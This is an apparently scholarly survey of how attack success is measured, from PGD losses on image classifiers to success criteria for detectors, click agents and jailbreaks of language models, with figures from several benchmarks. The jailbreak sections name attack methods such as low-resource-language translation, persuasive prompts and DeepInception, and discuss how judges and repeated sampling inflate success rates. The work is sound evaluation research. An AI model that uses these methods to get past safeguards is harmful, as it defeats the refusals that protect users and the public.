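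In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded all 20 steps of a PGD attack on small networks that classify pictures of clothing, using 3,000 images per network that the network classified correctly before the attack. Two networks adversarially trained with different budgets had similar mean loss curves but substantially different robust accuracies. They differed more clearly in the number of steps before the first wrong label than in mean loss, which is unsurprising because the step count uses the label criterion itself. The evidence is limited because the loss curves came from one starting point per image, while robust accuracy was based on the worst of three.

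### The margin

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Leaving ties aside, it is negative exactly when the model misclassifies the input, so its sign determines whether an attack succeeds. Unlike the success criterion, the margin also has a useful gradient. The table compares the margin with cross-entropy for the three kinds of ten-class prediction above.

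| Probability of the correct class | Highest other probability | Cross-entropy | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | −0.04 | wrong |
| 0.30 | 0.078 | 1.20 | 1.35 | correct |
| 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | 0.10 | correct |

Cross-entropy ranks the only successful attack last.

Robey and colleagues prove that an attacker can replace the yes-or-no problem with an equivalent one: maximizing the margin by which a wrong class's score exceeds the correct class's. The attacker searches for the perturbation that maximizes this margin for each wrong class. If the largest margin found is positive, the attack has succeeded. If the true maximum is not positive, no adversarial example exists within the budget. The proof assumes exact maxima, and a gradient search can fall short of them. With 30 steps per class, their attack still came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's robust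 accuracy on nine leading CIFAR-10 networks.

The "non-zero-sum" in their title refers to an asymmetry between attacker and defender. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it limits the error, but raising it doesn't guarantee that an attacker will cause one. They conclude that the defender should minimise cross-entropy on images that the attacker chose by margin. When they trained a network in the usual way, its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack peaked at 46.7% and fell to 39.9% by the end of training. With margin-based attacks during training, it peaked at 45.7% and ended at 45.4%.

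According to *ExGrad* (2026), a defender's training step that lowers the loss may barely improve the margins under attack, and may even shrink some of them. *ExGrad* therefore measures how each candidate step changes the margin before choosing one.

The negative of the margin equals the cross-entropy on the correct class plus the logarithm of the strongest rival's probability. An attack on the margin therefore pushes the correct class down and that rival up, whereas an attack on cross-entropy raises all the rivals in proportion to their probabilities.

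With two classes there is only one rival, so the difference disappears. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* shows that the gradients of the two losses then differ only by a positive factor. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the two attacks are identical unless the factor is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. In this 2026 benchmark, both reduced a quantum classifier's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that averages performance over the classes, to 0.033. An attack designed to move inputs as far as possible reduced it only to 0.501. On a measure of the classifier's kernel rather than its predictions, the loss-based attack was the weaker one by a factor of 6.2.

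### When the gradient vanishes

Cross-entropy can also fail because of rounding. Its gradient is a sum of terms weighted by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class, and by the probabilities of the other classes. When the model is almost certain of the correct class, all these weights are close to zero, and the computer may round the gradient to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the network looks robust even if it isn't.

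*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows that an attack's success can depend on the scale of a network's scores. In a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, nearly all the gradient entries were zero. Dividing the network's scores by a constant, which changes no predicted label, made the same attack far more effective.

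In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that the same network's accuracy after 100 steps of PGD was 79.12% with cross-entropy and 40.07% with the margin. When they divided each image's scores by the gap between the two highest before computing cross-entropy, accuracy was 40.15%. Rescaling alone removed nearly all of the 39-point difference, so rounding seems to have caused most of cross-entropy's failure on this network, rather than its tendency to prefer the wrong perturbation.

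The margin depends on the scale of the scores too. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores and reverses the sign. For a correct class at 10 and rivals at 8 and 5, the DLR is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5), or −0.4. Multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change this. Like the reversed margin, the DLR is positive only if the predicted label is wrong.

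*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the difference between probabilities, and reports that this beat other single attacks on leading RobustBench models. A similar objective did badly in Carlini and Wagner's MNIST experiment, probably because their search depended on the size of the gradient, while PGD uses only its sign.

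### Successes that an attack throws away

A search generates many altered images and returns one. Suppose that after step 5 the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51. After step 10, the last step, it gives the correct class 0.30 and spreads the rest evenly over many wrong classes, so the correct class ranks first again. The attack succeeded at step 5, but if it returns the last image or the one with the highest cross-entropy, it returns the image from step 10, and the evaluator records a failure.

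Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) that the versions of PGD then in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) all returned the last image. They call the result a "silent success" and looked for it in earlier evaluations of defences, using 100 test images for each. It affected 23% of images for k-winners-take-all, a defence that makes the loss surface very jagged, and 33% for a defence that randomly transforms its inputs. For k-winners-take-all, counting these successes would alone have lowered the robust accuracy from 67% to about 44%. Several further corrections lowered it to 9%. The 33% is harder to interpret because that defence's predictions vary from run to run.

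The remedy is to check the predicted label after every step and keep any image that meets the criterion. AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, does this by recording the best perturbation an attack finds instead of its last one. Keeping the image with the lowest margin also works, because that image is misclassified if any image from the attack was. The algorithm printed in Croce and Hein's paper keeps the image with the highest loss, which is safe with DLR but not with cross-entropy.

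### One criterion, several losses

In the following comparisons, an attack always succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label within the budget. Only the search changes.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because many evaluations had relied on PGD with cross-entropy and a badly chosen step size. Two of its four attacks use APGD, a version of PGD that Croce and Hein designed to start with large steps, halve them when progress stalls, and resume from the best point so far. One uses cross-entropy and the other a targeted form of DLR. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses no gradients.

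The best standard version of PGD reduced average accuracy across 43 networks to 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin and 50.47% with DLR. APGD reduced it to 54.00%, 49.46% and 48.53% with the same three losses. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to either alternative lowered the measured accuracy by four to five percentage points, while switching from PGD to APGD lowered it by only one or two.

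Averages hide the worst cases, such as a CIFAR-10 network that had 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but 0.00% under APGD with targeted DLR. If networks were ranked only by their accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, this one would have been far ahead of the network that was most robust under the full AutoAttack, which scored 61.74% under that attack.

Trying each wrong class separately also helps, even when any wrong class counts as success. An untargeted margin attack pushes the input toward whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and may switch away from one that would have succeeded later. Croce and Hein compared untargeted DLR with a version that targets up to nine wrong classes in turn. The targeted version reduced model accuracy further in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet, by up to 12.5 points. It used nine runs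 per image and the untargeted version used five, so part of the gain may come from extra computation. On nine MNIST networks, the untargeted version did better six times and worse twice.

Qin and colleagues made a similar comparison on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Their multi-targeted attack runs a separate search for every wrong class and succeeds if any search does. These are the results for four networks of the same size and type. CURE, like TRADES, is an earlier training method.

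| Training method | Accuracy without attack | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| Local linearity | 86.28% | 54.95% | 52.81% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 47.69% | 45.51% |

Adversarial training ranks first under the untargeted attack but third under the multi-targeted one, so a paper that used only the untargeted attack would recommend a different method. On the 10,000 test images, the multi-targeted attack broke 547 more of the adversarially trained network's predictions than the untargeted attack did, but only 112 more of the TRADES network's.

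Yu and colleagues show that the margin loss is not always better than cross-entropy. They ran 100 steps of PGD with each loss on 30 combinations of network and budget. The margin loss gave lower accuracy in 18 cases and cross-entropy did in the other 12. Cross-entropy's advantage was always less than one point, whereas the margin loss's was up to 2.7 points in 17 cases and 39 points on the network with vanishing gradients. Their own loss, which refines the rescaled cross-entropy, came within 0.1 points of AutoAttack on one leading CIFAR-10 network (65.95% accuracy against 65.87%). On another, which was trained to have large margins, it reduced accuracy only to 47.05%, compared with 39.76% for AutoAttack.

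Defences with unusual outputs can reverse the order completely. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD with both losses on 100 images per defence:

| Defence | Accuracy with cross-entropy | Accuracy with DLR |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 99% | 0% |
| A detector of adversarial images | 3% | 68% |
| Deep neural rejection | 2% | 20% |

Distillation produces extreme scores, which make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. Deep neural rejection, which can refuse to classify an image, tends to give nearly equal scores to images unlike its training data. This makes the denominator of DLR extremely small, and DLR stops being informative. An evaluator who doesn't know which problem a defence has needs to try both losses.

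Recent work still runs into these problems. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one CIFAR-10 training method kept 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. The two tests differ in more than the loss, so the loss can't account for the whole nine-point gap. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) gives a clearer case. Even after extensive tuning and with a budget of 255/255, which is no limit, APGD with cross-entropy did not reduce one network's accuracy to 0%. The researchers switched to DLR for their experiments.

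### When the loss measures harm

The label criterion treats all errors alike and ignores every change that leaves the label in place, which makes it unsuitable for a system that acts on the model's confidence. Suppose a hospital's software handles a scan automatically if the model's top probability is above 0.9 and otherwise sends it to a doctor. An attack that lowers the probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.95 to 0.60 doesn't change the label, but it gives the doctor an extra scan to read. If an attacker does this to thousands of scans, the delay could be serious. The loss reflects this damage, rising from 0.05 to 0.51 on each scan.

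The loss also distinguishes between errors that the label criterion treats as the same. If the model assigns a probability of 0.51 to a wrong diagnosis and 0.49 to the correct one, the doctor sees the scan and can correct the mistake. If the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.03, nobody checks. The loss is 0.71 in the first case and 3.51 in the second, so the more harmful error has the higher loss.

Confidence in the wrong label also matters when an attacker has to build the attack on one model and use it on another, because an image that barely crosses the first model's boundary may not cross the second's. Pintor and colleagues found this with a defence that compresses images before classifying them. DeepFool stops just past the boundary, and when they transferred its images from the undefended network, the defended network's accuracy was still at least 74%. PGD that maximised confidence in the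 wrong label reduced accuracy to 1%, but it also used an approximate gradient for the defence itself, so confidence doesn't account for the whole difference.

A margin that stays positive after an attack can also be informative, since a model that barely withstands an attack at one budget may fail at a slightly larger one. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) uses how far the margin falls under a low-compute attack to describe how fragile a model is across budgets.

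Even where confidence matters, cross-entropy may be the wrong measure of harm. It has no upper limit, so a handful of very confident errors can dominate the average. Lowering the correct class's probability from 1% to 0.01% adds as much loss as lowering it from 100% to 1%, but the harm in real decisions rarely grows at that rate. Comparisons between models are also unreliable unless their probabilities mean the same thing. Dividing the toy classifier's scores by ten leaves the predicted label unchanged but raises the loss on the unaltered tabby photograph from 0.32 to 0.92, almost as high as the successful attack raised it.

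If the system acts at a known threshold, the evaluator can use that threshold as the success criterion, as Foolbox allows. For the hospital, the evaluator would report the share of scans whose probability an attack lowers from above 0.9 to below it and, separately, the share that the attack causes to receive a wrong label with a probability above 0.9.

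## Success criteria for systems that output text, boxes or actions

The hospital's threshold turns probabilities into outcomes that an evaluator can count. Systems that output numbers, boxes, clicks or text need a similar rule to determine whether an attack succeeded. A changed label is easy to identify, but free-form output may change slightly in response to almost any change in the input.

Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so they can answer the same request in different words each time. If any difference in wording counted as a success, an attacker who altered nothing would succeed nearly every time. Evaluators therefore sort possible outputs into categories and check which one the output belongs to after the attack.

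### Tolerance bands for numerical predictions

For a predicted number, the natural categories are "close enough" and "too far off". Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, study predictors that return a band of values. For a linear predictor with input x and true value y, the prediction is wrong if

|y − w·x − b| > γ

where γ is half the width of the band. In the adversarial version, each data point comes with a region of permitted alterations, and the predictor fails on that point if any alteration in the region falls outside the band. If the attacker can alter only the input, this is the corrupted-instance criterion with a tolerance added. Campi and colleagues also allow regions that alter y, for problems where the true value may shift too.

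Training sets γ along with w and b, and a wide enough band contains almost every value. Judged by failure rate alone, a predictor with a band too wide to be informative would therefore score well, much as a constant classifier does on the prediction-change test. The training objective penalises wide bands, but readers still need the width to interpret the failure rate.

Other evaluators fix the tolerance in advance. *SwitchPatch* (2025) includes attacks on systems that estimate distances from images, and counts an attack as successful if the error is at least 14%, or 1.4 metres for an object 10 metres away.

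With labels, prediction change and the corrupted-instance criterion agree on every input that the model originally gets right. With a tolerance, they can disagree even on those inputs, because two numbers can both be close to a third but far from each other. Suppose the system estimates 9.0 metres for the object at 10 metres, which is acceptable. An attack that lowers the estimate to 8.5 metres moves it by only 0.5 metres, but succeeds under the corrupted-instance criterion because the error is now 1.5 metres. An attack that raises the estimate to 10.5 metres moves it by 1.5 metres but makes it more accurate.

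A tolerance also treats an error of 1.5 metres the same as one of 9 metres. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model systems that analyse databases, and reports relative error separately from the attack success rate. It also considers attackers who only want to waste computing resources. Such an attack can succeed even if the final answer is correct, so no test of the answer would detect it.

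### Boxes around objects

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. To decide whether a predicted box matches a real object, evaluators use intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 10 units on each side. A predicted box of the same size that is 3 units too far to the right has an IoU of 70/130, or 0.54. If it is 4 units too far, the IoU is 60/140, or 0.43.

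*ColorFD* (2026) counts an attack on an object as successful if no predicted box of the object's class reaches a threshold IoU with the true box. This is a corrupted-instance test for a single object. With a threshold of 0.5, the attack succeeds when the predicted box's offset grows from 3 to 4 units, although the detector still reports an object of the right class in nearly the right place. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) makes a similar objection to mean average precision, a standard score for detectors that depends on the same kind of matching. An attack can lower this score by making boxes slightly less precise, which may not endanger a self-driving car.

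For an object detector, a target-class criterion must specify a location as well as a label. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025) requires a box of the target class that sufficiently overlaps the original object's box. A detector can put a "dog" box and a "cat" box in the same place, so an attack can meet this criterion while the correct detection remains, which is impossible for a classifier that outputs one label.

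The closest equivalent of prediction change is in *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (2025), which compares the model's boxes on attacked video frames with its boxes on the original frames. The paper calls the original boxes "ground truth", although they may be wrong. One of its measures divides the number of boxes after the attack by the number before. A ratio of 0 means the attack removed every box, and a ratio above 1 means it added boxes. But an attack that removes two of four boxes and adds two false ones has a ratio of 1, the same as no attack.

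False boxes have no counterpart in ordinary classification, because there is no original object whose label could change. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) lists six goals for an attack on a detector: targeted and untargeted versions of mislabelling objects, making them vanish and inventing them. The paper's attack is a backdoor planted during training, but the goals apply more widely. Its "untargeted" mislabelling assigns each class a particular wrong class, so it is stricter than the usual untargeted rule.

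### Clicks inside and outside a region

*MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) attacks models that receive a screenshot and an instruction and output click coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000. An untargeted attack succeeds if the click lands outside the correct button or field, and a targeted attack succeeds if it lands inside a region the attacker chose.

Judging a click by the region it lands in ignores coordinate changes that don't affect the result. If the correct button extends from 400 to 460, a change in the model's horizontal coordinate from 430 to 431 still clicks the button, while a change from 430 to 530 misses it, even though each alters only one digit of the text.

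Some answers contain no valid coordinates, so no click takes place. Ran and Zhao count these as successes for untargeted attacks and failures for targeted ones. An attack that only garbled the model's output would therefore score 100% on the untargeted test and 0% on the targeted test.

The two criteria rank the two tested models differently. Untargeted attacks succeeded slightly more often on OS-Atlas (75.07% of tasks) than on UGround (72.93%), but targeted attacks succeeded much more often on UGround (62.67%) than on OS-Atlas (44.86%). The untargeted and targeted figures also cover different tasks, because only 896 of the 1,272 tasks had a suitable second element to use as a target. The targeted figure may matter more to users, because a click on an empty part of the screen counts as an untargeted success but may do nothing, while a click on "checkout" can spend money.

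### Three tests for a language model's answer

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a language model to produce content it would normally refuse to produce. Published studies use different criteria for success. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), success may mean that the model doesn't explicitly refuse, that it makes a substantive attempt to answer, or that its answer fulfils the harmful purpose of the request. A judge, which may be a person, a list of phrases or another model, applies the chosen criterion to each response.

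Three kinds of test resemble the three main criteria for classifiers:

| Test | The attack succeeds if | Closest criterion for classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | the response contains no refusal | prediction change |
| Opening string | the response begins with prescribed words | target-class success |
| Harm judge | a judge finds the response harmful and useful | comparison with the correct label |

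The refusal test sorts outputs into refusals and everything else. Like prediction change, it counts a changed output as a success whether or not the new output is useful to the attacker. But prediction change compares two outputs, while the refusal test usually checks only the response to the attack, so it counts a success even if the model would have answered the plain request anyway.

Like target-class success, the opening-string test checks for an output specified in advance. However, a target label is a classifier's whole output, while an opening string is only the start of a language model's response, which can begin by agreeing to help and then refuse. A response can also provide everything the attacker wanted without using the prescribed words. *One Object, Multiple Lies* uses a stricter string rule for image captions, which must contain the name of the target class and not that of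 the original. If the target is "dog", a caption that mentions only a "puppy" fails an exact match even though the attack has worked.

A harm judge is closest to a true-label test because it applies a standard from outside the model. Images in a test set come with correct labels, but nobody can label a response until the model has written it, so the judge has to assess each response and may be wrong. A harm judge also counts a much narrower range of errors as success. Under a true-label test, any wrong label is a successful attack, but if a chatbot replies with gibberish, a harm judge records a failed attack even though the chatbot has malfunctioned.

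Harm judges also differ in what they count as harm. The MLCommons standard gives a response two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how far it helps someone carry it out. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale is a violation, so a response can violate the standard without containing any useful information.

### How much the choice of judge matters

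Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3), using 50 harmful requests, and judged the results in three ways. Keyword matching counts a success if the response contains none of a list of refusal phrases. A classifier trained on human preferences gives each response a risk score. The third judge is a larger Qwen3 model that follows the instructions of StrongREJECT, a scheme for rating harmful answers. It decides whether the response is a refusal (r = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. The published formula for the score is

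(1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8

and the attack succeeds if the score is above 0.5. Ratings of 4 and 3 give 0.625, a success, and two ratings of 3 give exactly 0.5, a failure. The score measures whether an answer looks useful, so a specific and convincing answer that is factually wrong can still pass.

These are the success rates over all three models, with 150 cases per attack:

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
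|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Plain requests, no attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The attack that translates requests into low-resource languages ranks first of the eight under two judges and last under the third. In 31 of its 50 final responses, Vicuna only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or giving any help.

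The refusal test can also miss successes, because a response can apologise and then comply. For persuasive prompts on Vicuna, keyword matching counted the attack as successful on 92% of requests, and the Qwen3 judge on 100%. Nguyen and colleagues report that both methods scored the same responses. If so, every response to four of the requests contained a listed refusal phrase, yet the judge rated at least one response to each as specific and convincing.

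Nobody checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels in this setting, and some of the attacks used the same model. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim statistical significance, and the three models are far weaker than today's leading ones. The models' age matters little for comparing the judges. The gap of 93 percentage points is too large to be due to chance, and the translated requests largely explain it.

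### What an attack success rate estimates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use a medical analogy to ask when two attack success rates can be compared. If 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one survive for three years, these figures describe only the patients in the study. Concluding that the new treatment is better means using the figures to estimate survival rates in a wider population. Those population rates, called estimands, are what is being compared, and they must be of the same kind. Comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other would not show which is better, however many patients took part.

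An attack success rate is an estimate. To define what it estimates, a study has to specify which responses count as successes, which population of harmful requests it samples from, the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources, and how it combines several attempts at one request into a single result. In practice, the study uses a judge to approximate the intended definition of success and a list of test requests to approximate the intended population.

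On this view, two attack success rates support a conclusion about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, if their estimands are comparable (conceptual coherence) and the rates measure those estimands accurately (measurement validity). Confidence intervals and significance tests don't establish either condition, because they deal only with chance variation between samples.

Standardising the procedure isn't enough either, because a precise rule can still measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A judge applied in the same way to different systems can also make different errors on each.

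Their argument applies only to comparisons. A single harmful response proves that a system can produce one, and testers often look for nothing more.

### One success in 392 attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incomparable estimands is a 2023 study that reported success rates of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for an established one, against the same Llama 2 model. For the established method, the study generated and judged one response per request. For its own, it generated 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and judged only the one that a scoring model picked as most promising. Chouldechova and colleagues treat this as counting a request as a success if any of the 392 responses succeeded, after finding in their own experiments that the scoring model lowered the rate only modestly.

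If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a method has a 1% chance of success on each try (p = 0.01) and gets 392 independent tries (k = 392), its chance of succeeding at least once is 0.98. It would therefore score 98% under the rule used for the 0.89 figure and 1% under the rule used for the 0.31 figure. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from these two figures. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give the established method 392 tries, using candidates from its own search.

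The formula needs a separate p for each request because two models with the same average single-attempt rate can have very different rates after repeated attempts. For example, a model that always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the others has a rate of 20% after one attempt and after 20. A model with a 20% chance of complying with each request on each attempt also starts at 20%, but its rate reaches 99% after 20 attempts.

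Chouldechova and colleagues observed a similar effect when they sampled 49 responses per request under each of the 49 settings. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 0.2 under all but the most random settings, while the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the outputs became more varied. This happened because more requests had a small chance of success on each attempt, and over many attempts at least one success became nearly certain.

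Repeating a plain request many times can succeed about as often as a sophisticated attack. A comparison of 17 jailbreak methods counted a method as successful if any of about 50 attempts worked, but it allowed plain requests only one attempt. On Llama 2, it reported a success rate of 0.31 for plain requests and 0.88 for the best method, with most methods below 0.6. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each plain request on the same model, the rate was 0.83. The two studies' judges weren't identical, so the exact difference means little, but extra attempts could explain most of the methods' apparent advantage over plain requests.

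If an attacker can keep trying, it is reasonable to count an attack as successful when any attempt works, just as robust accuracy counts an image as lost when any attack breaks it. The success rate is then incomplete without the number of attempts, as robust accuracy is without ε. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success as a curve over the number of attempts. In their tests on Vicuna, an attack based on rewriting had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for DeepInception, when the rewriting attack could generate up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception only one. When each could generate at most five, DeepInception's rate was 66% and the rewriting attack's was 16%. The second comparison also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses doesn't explain the whole reversal.

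### Judges that make mistakes

A judge's errors can make equally vulnerable systems look different. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected reported rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The expected rates are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. The other figures determine the judge's error rates:

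| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Real successes recognised (TPR) | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Failed attacks counted as successes (FPR) | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Expected reported rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge produces more false negatives than false positives on system A, and the opposite on system B. An evaluator who knows the judge's TPR and FPR on each system can solve the formula for α, which gives (reported rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR), or 0.5 for both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method. This requires human labels for responses from each system and method, and a definition of success clear enough for people to apply.

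The choice of judge can reverse how models rank by attack success rate. In one 2024 study, a rule-based judge gave rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

The test requests can also be flawed. In the comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities. They found that complying with one would clearly violate the cited policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

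Repeated attempts magnify a judge's false positives. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successes, and these errors are independent, it will count at least one of 50 harmless responses as a success 39.5% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses from Llama 2 to each of their 50 plain requests. With one response per request, the success rate had been 0% under all three judges. With 100, it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the trained classifier and 50% under the Qwen3 judge. One researcher's informal reading put the rate at about 42%. Some of the responses counted as successes were incoherent, but the model does seem to have given harmful help with many requests that it refused when asked once.

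### Subtracting what the system already did

A system may give harmful answers or miss objects without any attack. Evaluators of image classifiers often account for such errors by counting only inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack. Another solution is to measure the system with and without the attack and report the difference. *AdvScene* (2026), which tests printed patches meant to mislead vision systems, does this because a detector can miss an object from a difficult angle even without a patch. Its "attack gain" measures only the failures that the patch adds.

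The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an AI benchmarking consortium, applies the same idea to language models. It uses 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. It tests eight open-weight systems on every request, in plain form and as altered by known attacks, using the same settings and automated judge throughout. The "resilience gap" is the rate of violating responses under attack minus the rate for plain requests. Both rates are calculated over individual responses, so trying more attacks on a request doesn't automatically raise them.

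| Kind of harm | Plain requests | Under attack | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

Nearly all the violations for violent crimes appear only under attack, while for sexual content the systems did slightly worse on plain requests than under attack. Without the baseline, the attacks would seem to affect both categories almost equally. The baselines rest on few responses (the 1.56% is three out of 192). The requests also aren't a random sample, because Maple and colleagues chose ones that most systems in a screening test had answered safely but at least two had not.

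Three of the eight systems had negative gaps. The benchmark's attack condition contains only altered requests, so an attack that makes things worse for the attacker produces a negative gap. Maple and colleagues suggest that the system may have failed to understand the altered request, that it may have recognised the attack, or that the judge may have failed to understand the response. Only recognising the attack would be a sign of robustness, and their results can't show which explanation is correct.

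The gap is also a net figure. Suppose a system answers 10 of 100 plain requests harmfully, and an attack adds 15 harmful answers but turns 5 of the original 10 into refusals. The gap is 10 points, although the attack succeeded on 15 of the 90 requests that the system had handled safely. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping the result for each request, so that both numbers can be calculated. They also recommend giving the plain requests as many attempts as the attack, because otherwise the gap includes the effect of repetition.

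Pairing removes only part of the judge's error. If TPR and FPR are the same in both conditions, the false positives largely cancel and the measured gap is (TPR − FPR) times the true gap. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 6 points. But Maple and colleagues report that responses to attacks are harder to judge than responses to plain requests. If no response were harmful but the judge flagged 5% of responses to plain requests and 15% of responses to attacks, the measured gap would be 10 points even though the true gap was zero.

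The judge's published error rates can't be used to determine how large this effect is. In validation, the judge missed 16.4% of violating responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the others. By the formula for judge error, a judge with those rates would flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, even if none were violations. The benchmark's overall violation rates in the two conditions were 11.08% and 18.65%, so the judge must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of non-violating responses there than in validation. Its actual error rates in the two conditions are unknown.
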